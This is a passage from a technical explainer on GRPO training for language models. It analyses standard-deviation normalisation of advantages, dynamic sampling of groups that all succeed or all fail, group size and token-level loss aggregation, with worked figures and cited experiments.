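To compute that average, let $z_i = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ as before, and let $\bar z_+$ and $\bar z_-$ be its means over the correct and the wrong responses. At the first gradient step on a batch, and leaving out the KL penalty and the length factor, the update for one prompt is

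$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \hat A_i z_i = \frac{1}{G}\left[k\,\frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}\,\bar z_+ - (G-k)\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\,\bar z_-\right] = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma}\,(\bar z_+ - \bar z_-) = \sigma\,(\bar z_+ - \bar z_-).$$

The last step uses $\sigma^2 = \mu(1-\mu)$. Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) had already used the same formula. Without the division, the update is $\sigma^2(\bar z_+ - \bar z_-)$.

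| Correct out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Coefficient with division ($\sigma$) | Coefficient without ($\sigma^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.331 | 0.109 |

The coefficient is largest for an evenly split group with or without the division, but the division makes it fall more slowly towards the extremes. A group with one correct response has 66% of the even group's coefficient with the division and 44% without it. So GRPO gives very easy and very hard prompts more weight than plain accuracy maximisation does, but still less than it gives to those the model answers correctly about half the time.

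The length of the update depends on the difference $\bar z_+ - \bar z_-$ as well as on the coefficient. When only one response is correct, $\bar z_+$ is the gradient of that response, so its noise is not averaged out. The squared advantages average 1 in every mixed group, so if noise dominates the individual gradients, GRPO's updates are about equally long for all mixed groups. In a lopsided group, though, less of that length is signal that remains after averaging over many groups.

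### From accuracy to an arcsine

In a very large group, the fraction of correct responses approaches the policy's success probability $p$, and the two means approach their expectations. For the correct responses,

$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid \text{correct}] = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p}.$$

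The wrong responses have total probability $1-p$, so the same steps give $-\nabla_\theta p/(1-p)$. The difference between the two is $\nabla_\theta p/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. Multiplying it by $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$ gives $\nabla_\theta p$, so without the division the policy climbs its average accuracy. Multiplying by $\sigma$ gives

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}.$$

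GRPO therefore ascends $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, averaged over prompts. Thrampoulidis and colleagues published this result in October 2025, as did Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

On this scale, raising a prompt's success rate from 5% to 6% adds 0.044, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds 0.020. But the success rate is easier to change when it is near 50%. In a policy with one parameter and a logistic function, $\nabla_\theta p = p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.048 at 5%. Dividing by the standard deviation changes these gradients to 0.5 and 0.22. The hard prompt gets more than twice the weight for each point of accuracy gained, but its update is still less than half as large.

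Statisticians have long used the same transform because it stabilises variance. The success rate observed in $G$ trials has variance $p(1-p)/G$, but after the transform the variance is about $1/G$ whatever $p$ is. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave open whether this makes training more stable.

The large-group limit overstates the weight on very hard and very easy prompts when groups are small. In the limit, the weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ grows without bound as $p$ approaches 0. In a group of finite size $G$, a lone correct response has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is also the weight at $p = 0$ in Davis and Recht's exact finite-group formula. It is 2.6 for groups of eight and 7.9 for groups of 64. A prompt solved 5% of the time has only a third more weight per point of accuracy than one solved half the time with groups of eight, but more than twice as much with groups of 64. Larger groups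 therefore give relatively more weight to very hard and very easy prompts. Implementations usually add a small constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero, and increasing that constant moves the objective back towards plain accuracy.

### Is the extra weight a bias?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call the effect a "question-level difficulty bias". Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), uses the reward minus the group mean as the advantage, and also drops the division by response length. They note that normalising advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but that it usually uses one standard deviation for a whole batch. Using a separate standard deviation for each question gives different questions different weights in the objective.

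This is a bias if the goal is average accuracy on the training questions. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other objective, but they doubt that one objective is best in general. A policy that always answers correctly maximizes every increasing function of $p$, so for a sufficiently flexible model the functions differ only in how training reaches that policy. They compare the dispute to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better choice depends on the task.

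The division by $\sigma$ is one member of a family of such functions. Dividing by the variance gives an objective close to the log-odds of a correct answer, and averaging the gradients of the correct responses alone gives one close to $\log p$. Their large-group weights differ widely:

| Rule | Objective | Weight at $p = 0.05$ | At 0.5 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean only | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
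| Divide by $\sigma$ | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Divide by $\sigma^2$ | $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ | 21 | 4 | 21 |
| Average the correct responses only | $\log p$ | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |

As the table shows, the division favours nearly solved prompts just as much as rarely solved ones. This weakens one argument for it, that it helps the policy with prompts it rarely solves. To emphasise only the hard prompts, one can multiply GRPO's advantages by the fraction of wrong responses in the group. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that this ascends $\arcsin\sqrt p + \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives a prompt a weight of 4.4 at $p = 0.05$ and 0.23 at $p = 0.95$.

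The weighting matters more when more prompts lie near the extremes. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) counted such groups in a run on problems with images, with 512 prompts per batch and eight responses each. Between 36% and 44% of the groups that contributed a gradient had exactly one correct or exactly one wrong response, and the share did not shrink over 60 steps. Groups with one correct response outnumbered those with one wrong response by 78 to 41 at the start, but were outnumbered by 82 to 51 at the end. As a model improves, more of the extra weight goes to problems it can nearly always solve.

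Bay and Yearick did a similar calculation for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with known solve rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the large-group limit, prompts solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time account for 24.7% of the total gradient with the division and 13.9% without it. When they simulated training with groups of eight, the shares were closer, at 17.0% and 14.3%.

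In that simulation, each of 6,000 prompts had its own one-weight policy. After 150 steps, the quarter of the prompts that were hardest at the start reached a mean solve rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. The result favours the division, but part of the lead may come from faster learning overall, since $\sigma$ is never above 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update. The prompts also shared no weights, so the simulation leaves out how gains on one prompt can help or harm another in a language model.

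### The division as a step size

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, offer a different defence, based on curvature. Gradient ascent can safely take long steps where the objective is nearly straight, but needs short ones where it bends sharply. For a simplified policy, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's success probability is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$, the variance of its reward. The variance can change during a step, but within a distance proportional to $\sigma$ of the current weights, the curvature is at most a constant times $\sigma$. Dividing the gradient by $\sigma$ therefore lengthens the steps on prompts whose objective is nearly straight.

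They use this to derive a convergence guarantee for GRPO that is tighter than the one for the gradient without the division whenever the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and steps, is below 0.4. This condition is easy to meet, because the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5 and is near zero for prompts that are almost always or almost never solved. In the runs where they checked it, the condition held almost the whole time.

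But the theorem compares two upper bounds, and a tighter bound does not prove faster learning. It also assumes that each question has one correct response, that the policy is a simple function of fixed features, and that the gradients of different prompts are orthogonal. On grade-school mathematics, Ge and colleagues found that the gradients were nearly orthogonal at first but became increasingly coupled during training. The theorem's assumption of exact gradients is further from practice. Real gradients are estimated from a few samples, and a longer step also multiplies their noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on that noise that, after the division, is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so the prompts that get the longest steps also have the noisiest gradients.

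Their experiments support the idea in some conditions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with groups of eight and three random seeds, using the learning rate that had worked best *without* the division. Final accuracies were as follows.

| | GSM8K, easier part | GSM8K, harder part | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by group standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| Divide by batch standard deviation | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
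| No division | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

The three methods overlapped for the first 100 iterations, when the prompts that produced a gradient had similar success rates. They diverged between iterations 100 and 300, as the success rates spread out. The step-size explanation predicts this pattern, since adapting the step to each prompt doesn't help if all prompts need the same step.

With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68% of its training prompts, the benefit disappeared. Accuracy on those prompts was 85.9% when dividing by the group's standard deviation, 85.4% when dividing by the batch's and 86.1% without dividing, and the spread between seeds was 0.6 points. On a harder training set, the same model scored about six points higher with group division than with none, but this was a single run on a small benchmark. Ge and colleagues give two further reasons to expect small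 effects. In groups of eight, the division can change the relative weight of two mixed groups by a factor of at most 1.5. AdamW, the optimizer they used, also largely cancels any factor common to all prompts, because it rescales gradients by their recent size.

Other small experiments gave mixed results. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a final accuracy of 0.60 with the division and 0.85 without it, while a 3-billion-parameter model reached 0.86 with it and 0.84 without. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports 80-step runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Removing both of the normalisations that Dr. GRPO drops gave accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 with two seeds, against 0.526 for the standard method, a difference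 no larger than the spread between seeds. The direction and size of the effect evidently depend on the model and the data, and a difference of a few points in one short run is weak evidence for or against the division.

### One standard deviation for the whole batch

A common compromise keeps the group mean as the baseline but divides by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, recommend this for reasoning tasks. (Their basic version, for general chat, samples one response per prompt and takes the mean from the batch too.)

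Suppose a batch consists of two groups of eight responses, one with a single correct response and the other with four. The centred rewards have a standard deviation of 0.424 across both groups. Dividing by it gives advantages of +2.06 and −0.29 in the first group and +1.18 and −1.18 in the second. The update coefficients of the two groups are 0.26 and 0.59, in the same ratio as without division. Batch normalisation thus keeps the relative weights of plain accuracy maximisation and sets only the overall scale. That scale still changes during training, because groups with identical rewards add zeros to the batch, which reduces the divisor and enlarges the updates from the remaining groups.

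One of Hu and colleagues' three arguments against dividing by the group standard deviation is that it biases the gradient, because the divisor depends on the same few rewards as the numerator. This is correct for the gradient of average accuracy. Another is that similar rewards bring the divisor close to zero and make the advantage "explode". This cannot happen as described, since no value in a group of $G$ can lie more than $\sqrt{G-1}$ standard deviations from the mean. Similar rewards do cause a problem when scores are graded. If half the responses score 0.50 and the other half 0.51, the division gives them advantages of −1 and +1, exactly as if half were wrong and scored 0 and half were right and scored 1, even though the 0.01 difference is trivial and perhaps just noise in the reward model.

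Finally, they argue that dividing by the group's standard deviation leads the policy to overfit simple prompts. They trained on only 30 competition problems from 2024 and tested on the 2025 competition. GRPO reached 95% on the training problems and solved none of the new ones, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts per problem, REINFORCE++ solved 40% of the new problems and GRPO almost none. But 30 problems are far fewer than any practical run would use, and the two methods differ in more than the divisor. In their test on mathematics with programming tools, the version with the group mean averaged 24.1% and GRPO 22.6%. That version also used a different KL estimator, so this comparison doesn't isolate the divisor either.

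In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared training techniques on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, varying the components separately. They too favour subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. On easy data, where most rewards in a batch are the same, they found training more stable without the division. *Magistral* (2025) reports no significant difference between normalising by group, normalising by minibatch and not normalising.

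### Random outcomes and overconfidence

In all these comparisons the correct answer was fixed, so the division could change how the model learned but not which answer it was trained to give. The division does more damage when a model has to predict the probability of a random event. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) studied this case in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. The model states a probability $\hat p$ that an event will happen, and its reward is $\log\hat p$ if the event happens and $\log(1-\hat p)$ if it doesn't. The expected reward is highest when $\hat p$ equals the true probability.

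Suppose the true probability is 0.8, and half the responses in a group state 0.8 while the other half state 0.9. If the event happens, 0.9 earns 0.118 more. If it does not, 0.9 earns 0.693 less. On average 0.9 does worse, by

$$0.8 \times 0.118 - 0.2 \times 0.693 = -0.044.$$

All responses to a prompt face the same outcome, so the division rescales the rewards separately for each outcome. The response of 0.9 gets +1 if the event happens and −1 if it does not, an average of $0.8 - 0.2 = +0.6$. The division has made the large penalty for being confidently wrong equal in size to the small bonus for being confidently right. GRPO therefore reinforces the worse forecast, and as the policy moves towards 0.9, the same comparison favours still more extreme forecasts.

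Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on synthetic data, with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each category with its own hidden probability. The policy was a table that chose a number from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. After training with GRPO, it chose the lowest available number for every category with a true probability below one half, and the highest for every category above one half. The calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.239 when dividing by the standard deviation and 0.002 without the division.

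They then trained Qwen3-4B on a real problem, predicting from the results of gene-editing experiments whether disabling a given gene would strongly affect a cell. On genes held out of training, the calibration error was 0.292 for GRPO, 0.036 for GRPO without the division, 0.040 for the leave-one-out baseline and 0.038 for PPO. GRPO was also worse at ranking likely effects above unlikely ones. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. It was between 67% and 68% for all four methods, because it depends only on whether a prediction is above or below one half. In the synthetic test, changing the clipping range made almost no difference, which leaves the division as the cause.

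Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extended the analysis to events with several possible outcomes. Let $q_j$ be the true probability of outcome $j$ and $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation of the rewards across responses when $j$ occurs. In a large group, dividing by the standard deviation pushes the forecasts towards

$$\tilde q_j = \frac{q_j/\sigma_j}{\sum_m q_m/\sigma_m}$$

instead of $q_j$. In the example above, $\sigma$ is 0.059 if the event happens and 0.347 if it does not, so the target is 0.96 when the truth is 0.8. With more than two outcomes, the shift can also flatten the forecast or move probability between outcomes, depending on the $\sigma_j$. In training runs with GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on questions from prediction markets, Ye and colleagues found that the division worsened the probability forecasts but left the accuracy of the top choice largely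 unchanged.

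## Groups that all succeed or all fail

If every response in a group gets the same reward, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. Dividing by $\sigma$ plus the usual small constant leaves the advantages at zero. Such a *silent group* takes as long to generate as any other but adds nothing to the policy gradient.

GRPO gives every response in such a group an advantage of zero because its baseline is the group's own mean reward. Suppose a policy solves a prompt 90% of the time and gets all eight responses in a group right. The expected reward is 0.9, so an accurate value model would give each response an advantage of about 0.1. GRPO instead subtracts the group mean, which is 1, and gets 0. The policy therefore learns nothing from these eight responses, although the gradient averaged over many groups still points in the right direction, as the leave-one-out argument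 showed.

### How often it happens

The responses in a group are independent samples. If each is correct with probability $p$, all $G$ are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Success probability | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ | $G = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 17% | 2.8% | under 0.01% |
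| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 3.8% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| Big-Math, all problems | 44% | 32% | 17% |

The last row comes from Bay and Yearick, who applied the formula to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's solve rates on Big-Math. As a check, they drew groups of eight from the 64 recorded responses to each problem. In 43% of those groups, all eight responses succeeded or all eight failed.

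The model attempted each problem 64 times. It never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%. Bay and Yearick conclude that these 11.2% provide no training signal at any group size, but that is too pessimistic for some of them. A problem with a true success rate of 1% goes unsolved in 64 attempts about half the time, and a larger group would eventually include a success.

### Fewer prompts, noisier gradients

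As a policy improves, fewer groups fail completely but more succeed completely. *DAPO* reports that the share of prompts with only correct responses kept rising during training. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the share of silent groups rose towards one as the policies mastered their prompts.

Training therefore becomes less stable as the model improves. If three quarters of the groups in a batch of 512 prompts all succeed or all fail, only 128 prompts contribute to the gradient. The loss still averages over 512, so the expected gradient shrinks to a quarter. The noise shrinks only to a half, because the standard deviation of a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms. The noise therefore doubles relative to the expected gradient. AdamW, which DAPO also uses, largely restores the length of the step but enlarges the noise along with the expected gradient.

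### Dynamic sampling and zero-variance filtering

DAPO's remedy is *dynamic sampling*, which replaces silent groups before each update. With the settings in *DAPO*, it works as follows.

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample 16 responses to each from the current policy.
2. Check the answers and discard every prompt with 0 or 16 correct responses.
3. Put the remaining groups in a buffer. If it holds fewer than 512 prompts, draw more prompts and repeat.
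4. Once the buffer is full, compute the advantages and update the policy.

DAPO's rule for discarding groups depends only on the number of correct answers, not on the rest of the reward. DAPO also penalises very long responses, so a group of 16 correct answers can have unequal rewards and nonzero advantages. The trainer still discards such a group under the published formula.

If the answers all succeed or all fail in a fraction $s$ of groups, filling the buffer requires sampling $1/(1-s)$ times as many groups as it holds. That is about 1.5 times as many for Big-Math with groups of 16, and four times as many when $s$ is three quarters. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, replacing such groups took 3.5 times as many samples but gave the fastest learning per step of the methods they compared.

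*DAPO* argues that sampling extra prompts need not slow training down. In a synchronous system, where the update waits for the whole batch, a few very long responses determine the generation time. Processors that finish early would otherwise sit idle, so they can work on the extra prompts. In a comparison on a baseline setting, the run with dynamic sampling reached the same accuracy sooner because it needed fewer steps.

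The argument that extra sampling adds little time depends on the extra prompts running alongside the others. The published algorithm checks for a shortfall of usable groups only after scoring a batch, and each further round must wait for its slowest response. Sampling surplus prompts at the start avoids this wait but may waste responses. An asynchronous system has less idle time to fill, so extra sampling is more likely to lengthen training.

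*Zero-variance filtering* drops groups with identical rewards without replacing them, which takes less computation. The sum of the policy gradients stays the same, since the dropped groups contributed zero, but the loss now averages over fewer groups. The comparison below uses the batch of 512 in which three quarters of the groups have identical rewards. It assumes that mixed groups are alike and that the loss is an average over prompts.

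| | Groups generated | Groups with a gradient | Expected gradient | Noise relative to signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep silent groups | 512 | 128 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Zero-variance filtering | 512 | 128 | 1 | 2 |
| Dynamic sampling | 2,048 | 512 | 1 | 1 |

Filtering thus corrects the length of the gradient, and only dynamic sampling also reduces the relative noise, at the price of more samples.

Filtering out groups that all succeed or all fail has a larger effect when the loss includes a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, since both terms also act on the tokens in those groups. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on problems that it initially solved at most once in 16 attempts, and found that these two terms made training unstable. Excluding the filtered groups from both terms reduced the instability, but removing the terms altogether gave higher rewards.

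### The bias in mixed groups

The objection in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, that the mean of a mixed group tends to be too high on hard prompts and too low on easy ones, applies directly to dynamic sampling, which keeps only mixed groups. If $p$ is below $1/G$ the mean is always too high, because even one correct response puts it at $1/G$. On average it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}.$$

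For a prompt solved 10% of the time and groups of eight, this is 0.176 instead of 0.1. The average mean-centred advantages in mixed groups are

$$\frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1-p^{G-1}} \ \text{ if correct}, \qquad -\frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^{G-1}} \ \text{ if wrong},$$

which gives the following figures.

| $p = 0.1$, $G = 8$ | Correct responses | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage against the true success rate | +0.900 | −0.100 |
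| Average advantage in mixed groups | +0.788 | −0.168 |
| Share of all responses | 10% | 90% |
| Share of responses in mixed groups | 17.6% | 82.4% |
| Share × advantage, true baseline | +0.090 | −0.090 |
| Share × advantage, mixed groups | +0.138 | −0.138 |

So a correct answer to a hard prompt gets too little credit and a wrong one too much blame. On easy prompts, a correct answer gets too much credit and a wrong one too little blame. At $p = 0.9$, a correct answer gets +0.168 instead of +0.1, and a wrong one gets −0.788 instead of −0.9. With groups of eight, mixed groups overestimate a correct answer's advantage only if the policy solves the prompt more than about 74% of the time.

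The last two rows show why the prompt's expected gradient still keeps its direction. Each correct response gets too little credit, but correct responses are more common in mixed groups than among all responses. These two effects offset exactly, so the total weight on correct responses and the total weight on wrong responses grow by the same factor, 1.54. Almost all of the shortfall in credit for correct responses comes from the harmless factor $(G-1)/G = 0.875$ from the leave-one-out comparison.

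When a trainer discards groups that all succeed or all fail, the way it replaces them determines how much each prompt counts relative to the others. If it samples the same prompt again until the group contains both successes and failures, it multiplies that prompt's expected gradient by 1.8 at $p = 0.1$ and by 3.0 at $p = 0.05$. DAPO draws new prompts instead. A prompt with $p = 0.1$ then passes the filter only 57% of the time, which cancels the factor of 1.8, so the relative weights are the same as without filtering.

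*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* reports a direct test of the bias, but the results give it limited support, because the group mean was too high for fewer than half of the problems. The test used 50 MATH problems on which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had got one of eight responses right, and sampled 128 responses to each. For 24 of the problems, fewer than 16 of the 128 responses were right, so the original group mean of one eighth had been too high. The same was true of 15 out of 50 problems from DAPO's training set.

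### Giving hard prompts more weight

The correction proposed in the same paper, HA-DW (History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting), keeps a running estimate $C$ of the policy's accuracy across recent batches. It multiplies each advantage by

$$\lambda\, e^{\pm|\mu - C|},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant. On prompts that are harder than the running average, the sign is positive for correct responses and negative for wrong ones, and on easier prompts it is the reverse. With $\lambda = 1.3$ and $C = 0.5$, a lone correct response among eight has its advantage multiplied by 1.89, while the seven wrong ones have theirs multiplied by 0.89.

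*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* reports the following average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks.

| | GRPO | With HA-DW | DAPO | With HA-DW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5% | 48.7% | 46.8% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6% | 52.5% | 50.7% | 53.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7% | 27.1% | 26.5% | 28.1% |

Five repeated runs of GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter model showed gains of 1.4 to 3.2 points on each benchmark, well beyond the spread between runs. Part of the gain came from longer responses. When both methods had the same budget of 120 million generated tokens, the average rose by 1.5 points instead of 2.2. The constant $\lambda$ also matters, since setting it to 1 gave only 47.4%. When the experimenters flipped the rewards on some hard prompts, the advantage over GRPO fell to 0.6 points, so the method relies on an accurate answer checker.

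These gains do not show that the bias had limited GRPO's performance. The listed settings turn filtering off even for the DAPO runs, so those runs may not have used dynamic sampling.

In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, Gan, Li and colleagues (August 2026) make a similar criticism of dynamic sampling. They compare average advantages in mixed groups with the averages over all groups, including those that all succeed or all fail. Keeping only mixed groups multiplies the average advantage of correct responses by $1/(1-p^{G-1})$ and that of wrong ones by $1/(1-(1-p)^{G-1})$. For $p = 0.1$ and groups of eight, the factors are 1.00 and 1.92. They conclude that on hard prompts the policy learns to avoid the wrong responses it has sampled instead of learning from the rare correct ones.

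The factors are correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because the change in the mix of responses cancels them, as in the table above. Correct responses also have a much larger effect on the policy, contributing nine tenths of the expected update at $p = 0.1$. The average gradients derived earlier are $\nabla_\theta p/p$ for a correct response and $-\nabla_\theta p/(1-p)$ for a wrong one. Multiplying the last row of that table by these gradients gives $1.38\,\nabla_\theta p$ from the correct responses and $0.15\,\nabla_\theta p$ from the wrong ones.

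Their method doubles the advantages of the correct responses when fewer than half the responses in a group are correct. Since both terms above are multiples of $\nabla_\theta p$, this multiplies the prompt's weight by 1.9 without changing the expected direction of its update, at least before accounting for clipping and differences in length. The method thus shifts the objective towards hard prompts, like the alternative weightings in the previous section. HA-DW has a similar effect on both hard and easy prompts, because on easy prompts it amplifies the wrong responses, which account for most of the update there.

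Gan and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models for 200 steps on DAPO's 17,000 problems, with groups of 16. The accuracies below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Multiplier for correct responses on hard prompts | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DAPO) | 34.6% | 41.5% |
| 1.5 | 39.0% | 44.9% |
| 2 | 39.6% | 46.9% |
| 2.5 | 36.3% | 44.5% |

The share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts (8 or 32, depending on the benchmark) also rose, from 55.9% to 62.1% for the smaller model and from 62.9% to 68.8% for the larger, so the policy did not just get more reliable on problems it could already solve. Gains of about five points are large for such a small change, but Gan and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each method and no repeated runs. They also did not try raising the weight of every response to a hard prompt, which would have shown whether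 singling out the correct responses matters.

### How large a group should be

Larger groups are silent less often, but every extra response to one prompt is a response that another prompt does not get. Bay and Yearick calculate how large a group must be for GRPO's average update to come close to the large-group limit. In a policy with one weight per prompt, the update is $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. This function is concave, so random variation in $\mu$ lowers its average. Since $\mu$ has variance $p(1-p)/G$, a second-order expansion gives

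$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma] \approx \sqrt{p(1-p)}\left(1 - \frac{1}{8\,G\,p(1-p)}\right).$$

A group therefore needs about $1/\big(8\epsilon\,p(1-p)\big)$ responses to get within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the limit. For 95% of the limit, this approximation gives 10 responses at $p = 0.5$ and 53 at $p = 0.05$. The exact numbers are 11 and 69, because the approximation does not fully account for groups whose responses all succeed or all fail. Groups of eight reach 93% of the limit at $p = 0.5$ and 54% at $p = 0.05$.

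If eight responses produce 54% of the limit and 69 produce 95%, the smaller group produces almost five times as much expected update per response, so a group of 69 isn't necessarily better for a hard prompt. These percentages measure how closely a group reproduces GRPO's large-group objective, and only experiments can show which size trains a model best. The dependence on difficulty comes from dividing by $\sigma$. Without the division, the average update is $p(1-p)(G-1)/G$, which falls short of its limit by the same fraction, $1/G$, for every prompt.

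Cheng and colleagues ran such experiments, using about 120,000 H200 processor-hours. They measured compute as the total number of responses (prompts per batch × group size × steps). In their main runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on an easy set of problems, which it initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, and on a hard set, which it solved at most once in 16 attempts. Group sizes ranged from 8 to 2,048.

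The best group size grew with the compute budget and then levelled off. With small groups, the model improved quickly at first because it could take more training steps for the same number of responses, but it reached a plateau sooner. On the easy set, with 32 prompts per batch, groups of 512 were best at the largest budgets, and groups of up to 2,048 did no better. With only 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best size stopped growing at 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting. Larger groups also worked better at high budgets for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, though the best size varied.

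On the hard set, the best size levelled off earlier, although the 95% requirement might suggest the opposite. Cheng and colleagues explain that with very large groups, most responses go to problems the model still cannot solve, while smaller groups allow more updates on problems it sometimes solves. On hard problems, larger groups were better for getting at least one of four attempts right, and smaller groups were better for getting all four right.

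Avoiding groups that all succeed or all fail is only part of the reason larger groups help. Cheng and colleagues also found that training on one problem can undo progress on another. At equal compute, training with groups of eight left the model solving some easy problems almost always and others almost never, although it had initially solved each of them at least 30% of the time. Progress was more even with groups of 128.

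They suggest choosing the group size based on the compute budget, keeping the number of prompts per batch as small as stable training allows, and using the remaining compute for more steps. But their main runs did not filter out groups that all succeed or all fail. Larger groups have uniform results less often, so some of their benefit may disappear in a trainer that already replaces such groups, as DAPO does.

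## Averaging over tokens and the pull on response length

Responses differ in length, so the trainer needs a rule for combining their token losses into one number. This rule, the *loss aggregation*, sets how much a long response counts relative to a short one.

### Three rules

Let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the clipped term for token $t$ of response $i$, and $T_i$ the length of that response. For one prompt, the three common rules are

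$$\text{GRPO: } \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}, \qquad \text{DAPO: } \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t}, \qquad \text{Dr. GRPO: } \frac{1}{GM}\sum_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t}.$$

GRPO averages the token losses within each response and then across responses. DAPO sums the token losses over the whole group and divides by the group's total number of tokens. Dr. GRPO, which also drops the division by $\sigma$, divides each response's summed loss by a constant $M$, such as the maximum response length. Changing the constant would only rescale the gradient.

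Suppose two of four responses are right, so the normalised advantages are +1 for the right responses and −1 for the wrong ones. The wrong responses have 100 and 1,000 tokens. The table gives each token's advantage times its weight, in ten-thousandths, using the same advantages for all three rules and $M = 2{,}000$.

| Response | Tokens | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 400 | +6.25 | +5 | +1.25 |
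| Right | 500 | +5 | +5 | +1.25 |
| Wrong | 100 | −25 | −5 | −1.25 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −2.5 | −5 | −1.25 |

GRPO penalises each token of the long wrong response a tenth as much as each token of the short one. DAPO and Dr. GRPO penalise them equally, so the long response as a whole counts ten times as much as the short one.

### Two meanings of "token-level"

"Token-level loss" can mean an average over the tokens in one prompt's group or over those in the whole batch. The objective printed in *DAPO* divides by the number of tokens in one group, but common code divides by the number in the batch. The default setting, "token-mean", does the latter in verl, the open-source library on which ByteDance built DAPO, and nano-verl's *Recipe* for DAPO describes the same setting as an average over all sequences in a mini-batch. The published DAPO runs therefore probably used the batch version.

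The two versions weight prompts differently. Suppose the responses to one prompt total 2,000 tokens and the responses to another total 20,000. The printed objective gives the two prompts equal weight, so each token of the first counts ten times as much as a token of the second. The batch average weights every token equally, which makes the second prompt count ten times as much as the first. If hard problems draw longer responses, the batch average gives them more weight than the printed objective does.

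According to the verl documentation, "token-mean" matches what both Dr. GRPO and DAPO recommend. For Dr. GRPO this is correct up to a scale factor, because dividing the whole batch's loss by one number doesn't change the tokens' relative weights. The factor shrinks as responses grow longer, but this matters little with AdamW.

Averaging separately on each processor is riskier because a change of hardware settings can change the objective. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* lists an option called "bnpo" that divides by the number of tokens in the local batch only. With one response per processor, this is the same as GRPO's rule. The default option, "dapo", divides by the number of tokens in the full accumulated batch.

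### Does dividing by length make wrong answers longer?

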